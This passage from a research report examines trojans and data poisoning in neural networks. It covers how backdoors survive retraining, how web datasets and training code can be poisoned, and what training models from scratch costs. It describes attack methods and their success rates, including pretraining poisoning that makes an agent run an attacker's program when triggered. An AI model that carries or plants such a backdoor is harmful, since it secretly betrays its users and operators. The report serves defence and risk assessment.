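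The last result depended on the user mixing clean examples of the old task into the second round so that the model would not forget that task. When Cui and colleagues left these examples out on the 1.5-billion model, the ASR fell to 67%, and accuracy on the old task dropped from 88% to 81%. Freezing some of the weights also preserved both the old task and the trojan. Users who try to keep a model's existing abilities may therefore keep its trojan too, at least if the attacker tied the trojan to one of those abilities.

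A trojan that survives almost perfectly in a small model with a simple task may not survive as well with harder tasks. Zhan and colleagues adapted Cui and colleagues' method to their own 7-billion-parameter software agent, using the partly overlapping data. After fine-tuning, the resulting trojan had an attack success rate of 52%, compared with 40% for the ordinary trojan and 80% for their own prepared trojan.

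### Robots

A trojan in a network that controls a robot can cause physical harm. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. They found that fine-tuning changes some parts of such a network 100 to 1,000 times less than others. When they confined the trojan to these stable parts, its ASR after clean fine-tuning averaged 91.0% in simulation and 79.8% on real robot tasks. BadVLA, an earlier attack on the same kind of network, achieved 38.8% and 36.6%. On one set of simulated tasks, a trojan from ordinary data poisoning averaged 7.8%.

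Zhou and colleagues measure success mainly by how far the trigger lowers the robot's chance of completing its task. In one group of simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 95.6% of the time without the trigger and 2.0% with it. A high attack success rate (ASR) shows that the trigger stops the robot from completing its task, but not that the attacker can make it perform a particular movement.

This experiment also qualifies the advice to train all the layers, since an attacker can choose weights that will hardly change even if the user freezes no layers.

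### Careless and prepared attackers

Retraining is a fairly good defence against an attacker who has not thought about what users will do with the model. If the user trains all the layers on a new task, the trojan often stops working or works only occasionally. Users can improve this protection by choosing data that the attacker is unlikely to have, but reinforcement learning probably will not remove what remains of the trojan. Even then, a remaining attack success rate of 7% or 20% is too high for an agent with access to valuable passwords, and the user has no way to find out the rate.

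An attacker who plans for retraining can keep most of a trojan's effect, even if the user trains every layer. The user is then protected mainly by the attacker's uncertainty about the task and data. A user with an unusual task may be quite safe, as the test with handwritten digits suggests, but one who adapts a popular model for a common purpose with public data is much easier to predict.

Planning ahead does not take much computing power. Each complete run of Jin and colleagues' experiments took between half an hour and six hours on one graphics processor. Retraining is therefore a sensible extra precaution with a model the user already has good reason to trust, but it does not make a model from an unknown publisher safe.

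## What risks remain after training from scratch

Users who train from random weights inherit no trojan from a supplier's network. But they still need data, software and computers, and most get at least some of these from someone else. An attacker can influence the finished weights through any of the three, and some are much harder to secure than others.

### Poisoned images from the web

A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything from its training data, so it usually needs far more examples than a fine-tuned one. Developers of language models and general image models rarely have billions of examples of their own, so they normally take them from the web, where anyone can publish.

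*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could cheaply tamper with ten popular image datasets. Many of these datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some addresses belong to expired domains, and whoever buys one of these domains controls what later users download from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of pictures. COYO-700M already had expired domains on the day of its release because its creators had taken almost a year to collect it.

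People were still downloading these datasets years after publication. The researchers bought several of the domains and served no pictures from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify one particular picture. This shows that a tiny share of the data can change what a network does, although the attack was not a trojan because it had no trigger. They cite earlier work in which poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough for some trojans.

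"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports no evidence that anyone had poisoned a dataset by buying expired domains that hosted its images. A search of one dataset for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images found a single case, a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. A sample of domains from LAION-400M contained nothing that looked malicious.

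Dataset creators can provide a hash of every picture so that users can discard any that have changed since they were collected. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after the researchers warned their maintainers, but three large datasets published later had none. The checks also reject pictures that a site's owner has merely resized, and they can't detect a picture that an attacker poisoned before the creators collected it.

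Text datasets have a similar weakness. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but people train on periodic copies of the site, and an edit that is online when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that outsiders could predict when each article would be copied. They recommended copying the articles in random order, or waiting long enough for moderators to correct them.

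### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of the data that the attacker controlled. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

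The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from random weights. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, or about 260 billion for the largest model. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

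The trojan made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicated noticeably garbled text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model was not protected by having been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

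Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trojan that made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In each case, the German trojan needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time.

Anthropic describes the trojans in the study as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a model can learn, so a trojan more useful to an attacker may need more documents. The largest model was also small compared with leading commercial ones, and the number of documents needed might rise at larger, untested sizes.

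### Why the number matters more than the percentage

If a trojan needed a fixed share of the training documents, an attacker would have to plant more documents in a larger dataset, which would make the attack harder. Earlier experiments often assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this would mean 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If the trojan needs a fixed number of documents, a larger dataset gives no such protection. It may even help the attacker, because the dataset's creators have to collect text from more sites.

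If an attack needs a fixed number *k* of poisoned documents to reach the training data, and a filter removes a fraction *r* of them, the attacker has to plant *k*/(1 − *r*). With *k* = 250, a filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. Writing that many documents by hand is hard, but an attacker can easily produce them with a program that writes and posts text.

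Poisoning is easier to detect and prevent in a small dataset. Among 5,000 documents that a company has written itself, 250 strange ones would stand out, and an outsider would have trouble adding them. Careful inspection can still miss poisoned examples, because their labels may be correct. Wang and colleagues describe several attacks on image classifiers in which every poisoned picture keeps its correct label.

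### How much planted text reaches a training set

A document published on the web may never enter anyone's training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that comments an attacker posts under other people's web pages would be included. They simulated posting comments on saved copies of real pages, then ran the tools that developers of open language models use to extract and filter text.

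Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. The extraction tools kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment could reach the final dataset from about 0.13% of all pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). That is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset they used for comparison. At this rate, an attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset. They consider this feasible with automated posting.

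The figure is probably too high for a real attack. Some sites require an account or remove suspicious comments, and a sudden flood of similar text might attract attention. But the filters did little to separate planted comments from genuine ones, 7.2% of which passed.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural text but preserved about two thirds of planted factual claims. Rewriting might therefore have removed the trojan that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents, but it might not remove one that an attacker describes in ordinary prose.

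Training from scratch doesn't necessarily carry a greater risk of data poisoning than reusing a model. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb, another popular dataset. If a user training from scratch and the publisher of a pre-trained model both start from this archive, they face much the same poisoned data. The user at least knows which documents went in, though a large publisher may have better filters.

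### Whether the developer's later training removes the trojan

Developers first pre-train a language model on a large body of text, then train it further to act as an assistant or a software agent. A developer who trains from scratch carries out every stage, and the later ones usually use smaller datasets that are easier to check. Poisoned web text would matter less if these later stages removed any trojans the model had learned from it.

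Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish trojans survive further training. They continued to pre-train the model with the German trojan on clean text, and its attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. They then fine-tuned it to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and the ASR dropped almost to zero. But this fine-tuning trained the model directly against the trojan's behaviour, which a developer unaware of the trojan could do only by luck. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on persistence inconclusive. They cite an earlier study in which gibberish trojans survived later training, while trojans that unlock harmful answers mostly did not.

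In the most thorough test so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from random weights on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When triggered, the trojan made the agent run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which might occur on the company's own computers without the attacker's help.

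The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are not comparable with ASRs for single tries, because an attack that succeeds in only about 8% of single tries can reach 92.7% over 32 tries. Still, that may well be enough for an attacker who needs to get into one computer.

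The agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and the poisoned models did as well on ordinary tests as clean ones. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the result was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three later stages of training. A developer who tested the model straight after pre-training, before those stages, would have seen little sign of the trojan, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive instructions.

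The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact produced the results in the table, while sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour gave only 3.2% and 0.0% on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a learned pattern of response but leaves a learned "fact" intact. The prose documents are also harder to filter out than the sample conversations, which are easier to spot.

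The main reason to be cautious about these results is the amount of poison the attack required. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker had to plant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. The stronger file-path trigger was not tested at this level. A trojan that makes an agent act therefore seems to need much more poison than one that produces gibberish, at least if it has to survive later training.

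Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the trojan, and they expect the problem to be at least as bad in commercial models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite. They planted a preference for one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The experiments differ in almost every way, including whether they used a trigger, so neither refutes the other. But their conflicting results make it hard to predict from small models what will happen in very large ones. Hu and colleagues also cite Souly and colleagues as showing that such trojans survive later training, but Souly and colleagues did not find that.

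### Training code

*Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) points out that even the many organisations that train on private data on their own premises remain exposed through their software. Almost everyone's training code relies on public libraries, which in turn use other libraries.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that an attacker can add a trojan by changing only the part of the training code that computes the loss. During training, the altered code makes poisoned copies of the user's own clean examples and adds a second loss that rewards the trojan. It balances the two losses so that the network also learns its proper task. The researchers call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished network. They used it to build image classifiers with trojans triggered by a single pixel or a physical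 object, and a network that secretly switches to a different task that violates people's privacy.

In the earlier equation θ = *P*(θ₀, *D*, *r*), the data *D* and the initial weights θ₀ are clean, but the program *P* depends on the trigger, so the final weights do too. Even the most careful handling of the data would not prevent this.

Ordinary software tests are unlikely to reveal the change, because the network still trains normally on its main task. *Deep Learning Backdoors* considers the attack realistic partly because many machine-learning projects don't test whether their code computes the right thing. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) adds that loss-computing code is hard to audit in practice, and that this kind of attack could reach more victims than any other because many people use the same library. But computing a second loss takes extra time, which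 someone who knew how long training should take might notice.

Attackers have tampered with public software, as in the Miasma attack on a public library of JavaScript code. Their aim was ordinary malware, but someone with the same access to a training library could change a loss function instead. The change would consist only of arithmetic, with no suspicious network connections or hidden programs.

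Users can reduce the risk by keeping to a fixed version of each library, recording its hash, and reading the changes before they update. Getting models from verified sources requires the same precautions, but they are more effective for libraries because people can read source code, whereas nobody can find a trojan by reading a model's weights.

Fine-tuning normally uses the same libraries as training from scratch, so a user who fine-tunes a downloaded model runs the same risk and also depends on the code the publisher used to train it.

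### Architectures and compilers

A trojan in a published architecture can survive training from scratch because training changes a network's weights but not the operations it performs on them. Wang and colleagues describe an attack by Clements and others that alters those operations. Most detectors at the time analysed the weights, so they missed it.

This risk is small for someone who writes a simple, well-known architecture themselves. It is greater for people who copy a long, complicated definition from a stranger and run it without understanding each step.

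After training, a compiler translates the network into instructions for a particular chip, often rearranging or combining operations to make them faster. An altered compiler could add an operation that appears in neither the weights nor the architecture. The user can compare the compiled network's outputs with those of the uncompiled network, or of a version made by an unrelated compiler, but the outputs would match on every input without the trigger. To find the added operation, someone would have to examine the compiler or the instructions it produces.

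### Paying someone else to train the network

A user who specifies a new network, supplies clean data and pays a provider to train it faces the outsourced-training risk that Gu and colleagues studied. The provider can return a trojaned network, and testing the network on held-out examples will not reveal the trojan.

The user could instead try to verify the training. The provider saves the weights at regular intervals and records all its random choices. The user then reruns training from some of the saved points and checks that each run produces the next set of saved weights. Unlike someone who downloads a model from a hub, the user knows what data the provider should have used. A successful check shows that the agreed program, run on the agreed data, produces the recorded weights.

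Repeating everything would take as much computation as the training, so the user would want to check a random sample. If the provider cheated in *m* of the *n* stretches of training and the user repeats *c* stretches, the probability of finding the cheating is roughly 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᶜ. This works well against a lazy provider. If the provider skips a tenth of the work, repeating 30 stretches would reveal it about 96% of the time.

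Repeating a sample of the training works badly against trojans, because a trojan takes so little training. Souly and colleagues' German trojan reached a high ASR after four batches of poisoned text, in a model whose full training has 143,000 batches. All four would fit into one stretch, so *m* can be 1, and the probability of finding the cheating is then *c*/*n*, the share of the training that the user repeats. A 95% chance of catching the provider therefore requires repeating 95% of the training. The last stretches are always worth checking, because no clean training follows that could weaken the trojan, but a provider who expects this can cheat a little earlier.

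The user also has to accept small deviations from the recorded weights because computers round differently. A dishonest provider may be able to hide small changes within that tolerance and spread them over many stretches of training.

There are other ways to verify the work:

- The user can pay two unrelated providers to do the same training and compare the results. This doubles the price but catches any cheating larger than the rounding differences, unless the providers work together.
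- Some processors can sign a statement of which program they ran and on what data. The user then has to trust the maker of the processor, and the program still has to be clean.
- A provider can produce a cryptographic proof that it did the computation correctly. The user can check such a proof quickly, but producing one takes far more computing than the training itself, which rules it out for large networks.

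None of these methods detects poison that was already in the user's own data or code.

Training a model oneself on rented computers is safer than outsourcing the training entirely. The company that owns the machines could still interfere, but it would have to alter a process it doesn't control, and the user can monitor the run and keep intermediate copies of the weights elsewhere.

### Hosted models

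If another company runs a cleanly trained network, it can change the network after training. The company has an innocent reason to do so, since storing each weight with fewer digits makes a model cheaper to run. It could also replace the network with a cheaper or trojaned one.

People who trained the network themselves can compare the service with their own copy. This is easy for an image classifier, because both should give almost the same probabilities for the same picture. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the user has to send many prompts and compare the two sets of answers statistically. This can reveal a much smaller model or a carelessly compressed one, but it will not reveal a trojaned copy that behaves like the original on every prompt without the trigger, just as a held-out test cannot.

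Someone who uses a provider's closed model has no copy to compare it with and cannot retrain it or inspect its weights. They can still block dangerous actions, for example by requiring a person to approve every command before an agent runs it. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of safeguard for agents generally, because it works whether or not anyone knows the trigger.

### Routes and policies

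The table below compares how the three policies affect each route of attack. "Closes" means the attacker can no longer use the route, "narrows" means the attack becomes harder or less effective, and "leaves open" means the policy makes little difference. The last column assumes the user does no further training. The last two rows apply only to people who pay a company to train or run their network. Using one's own machines closes both of those routes under any of the policies.

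| Route | Training from scratch | Reusing and retraining on clean data | Reusing only verified models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan that a supplier put into the weights | Closes | Narrows, less so if the attacker prepared for retraining | Narrows, since the publisher may be dishonest or hacked |
| Poisoned pre-training data | Closes only if the user controls all the data | Narrows | Leaves open unless someone examines the publisher's data |
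| Poisoned data for the user's own task | Leaves open | Leaves open if the data are not as clean as the user believes | Closes |
| Altered training code | Leaves open | Leaves open for the user's training, narrows for the publisher's | Leaves open at the publisher |
| Altered architecture | Closes if the user designs the network | Leaves open | Narrows |
| Altered compiler | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
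| Dishonest training service | Leaves open | Leaves open | Closes for the user, but the publisher may have used one |
| Hosting service that changes the model | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |

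## What training from scratch costs in compute, data and accuracy

Training from scratch protects users from trojans in a supplier's weights, but researchers have long considered it too expensive for most of them. Gu and colleagues observed in 2017 that training a large network took weeks on many graphics processors (GPUs), computing power that individuals and even most businesses rarely had, whereas fine-tuning took only hours on one GPU. Amazon's rental price for a machine with 16 GPUs reached its maximum of $144 an hour two days before that year's deadline for a major machine-learning conference. Liu and colleagues wrote the same year that ResNet, a standard image classifier, took a few weeks to train even on a state-of-the-art GPU.

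Since then, training a network of a given quality has become much cheaper, but the networks people want to use have grown. Cost is still a common reason for reusing models. *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2022) adds that reuse lets many organisations share both the expense and the environmental burden of training.

### Estimating the computing

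A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the weights and biases) and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to compute its output. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in total. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token. For these, *N* is the number of active parameters, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

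Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 58,000 hours, so 100 of them would take 24 days. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, this costs about $146,000. Fine-tuning all the weights of the same model on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 0.3 GPU-hours, and costs 73 cents. Training from scratch costs more because it uses 200,000 times as much text; the cost per token is the same.

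The assumed speed is realistic for a well-run project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI trained from scratch and published with their data and code. The smaller model trained at 7,700 tokens a second on each Nvidia H100 GPU, which was 43% of the chip's peak speed, or a little over 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

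At 7,700 tokens a second, however, 2 trillion tokens would take 72,000 GPU-hours, about a quarter more than the estimate. Most of the difference probably arises because the short formula ignores attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with earlier ones. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a fuller formula that adds 12*LHdS* operations per token, where *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of attention heads per layer, *d* the size of each head and *S* the passage length. Attention therefore takes up a larger share of the computation when the model trains on longer passages. *Search From the Start* (2026) reports operation counts between 13% below and 22% above the short formula's result for models with 0.36 to 3.3 billion parameters.

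Ettinger and colleagues use a reasonable price of $2 per H100-hour. *nanochat*, a program for training small language models, gives a price of about $3 in early 2026. At these prices, 72,000 GPU-hours cost between $144,000 and $216,000.

Newer chips do not necessarily make training much faster. The Beam developers used Nvidia's B300, whose peak speed is more than twice the H100's, but they reached only 21% of that peak in pre-training. This was about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, not much more than the Olmo developers got from the H100. Chips older than the H100 are considerably slower. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, also trained on 2 trillion tokens, took over 184,000 GPU-hours on A100s, according to *Collaborative Hardware and Software Design in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024).

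### Image classifiers and small language models

The same method gives a rough current cost for the image classifier that took weeks in 2017. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) describes a typical training run as 100 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. ResNet-50, a common version of ResNet, needs about 4 billion multiplications and as many additions to classify one picture, and about three times that to train on it. The whole run therefore takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Image networks tend to use GPUs less efficiently than language models do, but even at 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would take less than nine hours on one GPU and cost about $20. If this estimate were ten times too low, the run would still cost only about $200.

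Andrej Karpathy's nanochat lets people train a small language model from random weights. By March 2026, it took about two hours and $48 on eight H100 GPUs to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 to train. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in January, when the nanochat run still took three hours, Karpathy estimated that the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen by a factor of 2.5 every year.

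The latest reduction in training time, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, came from switching to a dataset published by Nvidia. Anyone who follows this recipe avoids using other people's weights, but an attacker may have poisoned the third-party text they train on. GPT-2 is also very weak by current standards, and Karpathy says that using his model is "a bit like talking to a kindergartener".

Researchers regularly train somewhat larger models for their experiments. In *LinMix* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters took 233 GPU-hours on 32 billion tokens, and one with 4 billion parameters took 1,700 GPU-hours on 80 billion tokens. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) reports about 1,000 GPU-hours for a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. GPU time can vary widely between models of the same size. A model with 1 billion parameters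 in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) took 5,700 GPU-hours on the older A100, about 24 times as many as the one in *LinMix*, mostly because it processed more text on a slower chip.

*Optimal Splitting* describes a run of 7,000 GPU-hours, or 42 GPUs for a week, as potentially too expensive for many practitioners and researchers. Renting the GPUs would cost between $14,000 and $21,000.

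### Large open models and frontier models

The larger Olmo 3 model is a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, and its developers published everything. It took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole cluster for that period at $2.75 million. Pre-training and two shorter stages after it took about 47 days. Post-training, which taught the model to reason through problems and follow instructions, took another nine.

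The Swiss universities behind Apertus used more compute. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training their 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and around 6 million GPU-hours. The short formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is 7% lower. The developers estimate that the computing used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

Companies publish less about their most capable models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours of training for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It gives no training time for Kimi K2, an earlier version of the model on which Cursor based Composer 2. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula implies 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2 million GPU-hours at the assumed speed. Ettinger and colleagues cite a training cost of $5.576 million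 for DeepSeek V3, another large Chinese model.

| Model trained from scratch | Parameters | GPU-hours | Rent at $2–3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nanochat*, equal to GPT-2 | not given | 16 | $32–48 |
| Smaller model in *LinMix* | 1 billion | 233 | $470–700 |
| Larger model in *LinMix* | 4 billion | 1,700 | $3,400–5,100 |
| Olmo 3, including post-training | 32 billion | 1.38 million | $2.8–4.1 million |
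| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion, 5 billion active | 2.1 million | $4.2–6.3 million |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 6 million | $12–18 million |

The last column applies one range of prices to several types of GPU, so it is only a rough guide.

None of these is a leading closed model, whose developers rarely publish comparable figures. As an indication of scale, the formula puts a run of 10²⁶ operations, 15 times as many as Apertus needed, at about 69 million GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost around $170 million, which few organisations could pay to avoid a trojan.

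### What the estimates leave out

The formula assumes that training runs without failures or interruptions. The first and longest stage of training the large Olmo 3 model used about 977,000 GPU-hours, including restarts after crashes. At the measured speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, the same text would have taken 779,000 GPU-hours. Apertus's figure of 6 million GPU-hours also excludes failures and downtime. Its developers think a repeat run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. If the 7-billion-parameter model in the worked example needed a quarter more time than its measured speed implies, as Olmo 3 did, training it would cost about $225,000.

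Experiments add to the compute required. Those reported in *LinMix* took about 34,000 GPU-hours, but preliminary work and failed jobs brought the project's total to about 51,000. The Olmo developers worked out their methods on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before training the large one, and the $2.75 million does not include this work. Post-training also required repeated attempts. For one stage, they tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. After the first release, they spent another 21 days on 224 GPUs improving the model.

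Salaries add to the cost of training. The Olmo 3 paper has 67 authors, some of whom presumably worked on it only part of the time. Thirty people paid $100,000 each for a year would cost $3 million, more than the computing. For small models, salaries are an even larger share of the total, since a nanochat run costs $48, much less than hiring an engineer.

Preparing training data takes work, even when the data are free to download. The Olmo developers released 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and their tools for removing duplicates, which saves other developers much of this work. An organisation worried about poisoning would still have to check the text or collect its own.

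### The cost of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes so little computing that people can do it at home. *LLMQ* (2025) describes fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on school mathematics problems. Two passes through the data took about 30 minutes on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, and 90 minutes on a cheaper card. Defences that retrain a suspect network, such as T-Core, don't take much computing either.

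Adapting a model to new languages takes far more text. Llama-SEA-LION, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama for South-East Asia, was trained on another 200 billion tokens and then tuned to follow instructions. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 76,000 GPU-hours for this work. That is about an eightieth of what the Swiss used for a model of the same size, but it would still cost a government at least $150,000. The adapted model still depends on Meta's weights.

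An organisation that has trained one model from scratch can save computing in the same way by reusing its own weights. According to Project Apertus's technical report, the Swiss developers built Apertus 1.5 by continuing to train Apertus 1.0. They trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more tokens, compared with 15 trillion the first time, so by the formula this stage took about 13% as much computing. It added the ability to understand images and sound. *Optimal Splitting* describes a similar saving for organisations that need several specialised models. They first train one general model, in this case with 47% of the computing budget, and then train a separate copy for each subject.

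### When a network trained from scratch is as accurate

Paying for more computing does not help a user who has too few training examples. Kaiming He and colleagues tested how many are enough by training networks to find and label objects in photographs from COCO, a standard dataset, starting either from random weights or from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right objects in the right places. They also tried PASCAL VOC, an older dataset whose scores are not comparable with COCO's.

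| Training images | Score from scratch | Score with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| COCO, 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| COCO, 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| COCO, 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| COCO, 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| PASCAL VOC, 15,000 | 77.6 | 82.7 |

With 10,000 or more COCO images, pre-training saved time but did not improve the final score. On the full dataset, the pre-trained network had almost reached its best score after 180,000 training steps. The network trained from scratch was still at 36.8 by then, and needed a total of 540,000 steps to catch up. Earlier researchers had often compared the two after the same short training, which made training from scratch look worse than it was.

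Kaiming He and colleagues point out that pre-training takes resources too. Including the ImageNet pictures, the pre-trained network had seen more images in total than the one trained from scratch. This is a good argument about the total resources society uses, but someone who downloads the network does not have to do the pre-training.

With 3,500 images or fewer, the network trained from scratch learned the training images as well as the pre-trained network did but performed far worse on new ones. The researchers had chosen the training settings to suit the pre-trained network, so they also searched for the best settings for training from scratch on 1,000 images. This raised the score only from 3.5 to 5.4.

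Whether training from scratch can match pre-training depends on more than the number of images. On PASCAL VOC, which has 15,000 images, it never caught up, even with eight times as many steps. Kaiming He and colleagues suspect this is because each picture contains only 2.3 labelled objects on average, compared with about seven in COCO, and the dataset has fewer categories. They also found that pre-training on ImageNet helps least when the network has to locate things precisely. An ordinary classifier, which only names what is in a picture, may therefore need more than 10,000 images before it can do without pre-training.

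A hospital with 1,000 labelled scans would probably lose a lot of accuracy by training from scratch. It could label more, but if a specialist needs five minutes for each scan, another 9,000 would take 750 hours. The specialist's time would cost far more than the computing. Getting the scans from outside instead would increase the risk of data poisoning.

Language models need much more data. The researchers who poisoned models with 250 documents trained them on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a company with 10 million tokens of its own text could train only a tiny model with 500,000 parameters, although the same text is ample for fine-tuning a model with billions. Almost anyone who trains a useful language model from scratch therefore needs text from other people.

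### Accuracy compared with downloaded language models

A developer with enough data and money may still end up with a less accurate model than one they could have downloaded. Ettinger and colleagues compared the improved version of their large Olmo model with a Qwen model of the same size, which Alibaba had trained on about six times as much text. Olmo scored higher on competition mathematics problems from 2025 (78.1% against 70.9%) but lower on programming (83.3% against 90.2%) and difficult science questions (57.5% against 67.3%). Olmo's developers made this comparison and chose the tests.

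Using more compute does not guarantee a more accurate model. Apertus used more than four times as many GPU-hours as Olmo 3 but scored 27.9% on the same science questions and almost zero on the competition mathematics. This is partly because its developers had other aims. They covered more than 1,000 languages, left out text with restrictive licences, and did not add a step-by-step reasoning mode until version 1.5. An organisation that trains its own model for security reasons may have to accept similar restrictions on its data, since it will want to leave out text it cannot trust.

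### Training a smaller model

Some users who cannot afford to train a large model could train a small one. At the measured speeds, pre-training would take about 214,000 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and 779,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one, so the smaller model needs a little over a quarter of the compute. The table compares both models, before post-training, with Qwen3 8B, a small model that anyone can download. The scores are averages over groups of tests.

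| Tests | Olmo 3, 7 billion | Olmo 3, 32 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54.7 | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| Programming | 30.7 | 39.7 | 46.1 |
| Science, multiple choice | 66.4 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 78.2 | 85.6 | 84.8 |
| General question answering | 72.5 | 79.8 | 71.1 |

The smaller Olmo model scored between 7 and 9 points lower than the larger one in every group of tests. The gap was sometimes wider on individual tests. On one common set of programming problems, the smaller model scored 49.1 and the larger one 65.8. Alibaba's small Qwen model beat both Olmo models at mathematics, programming and science. A user who trained a model from scratch instead of downloading Qwen could spend millions of dollars and still have a weaker programming model.

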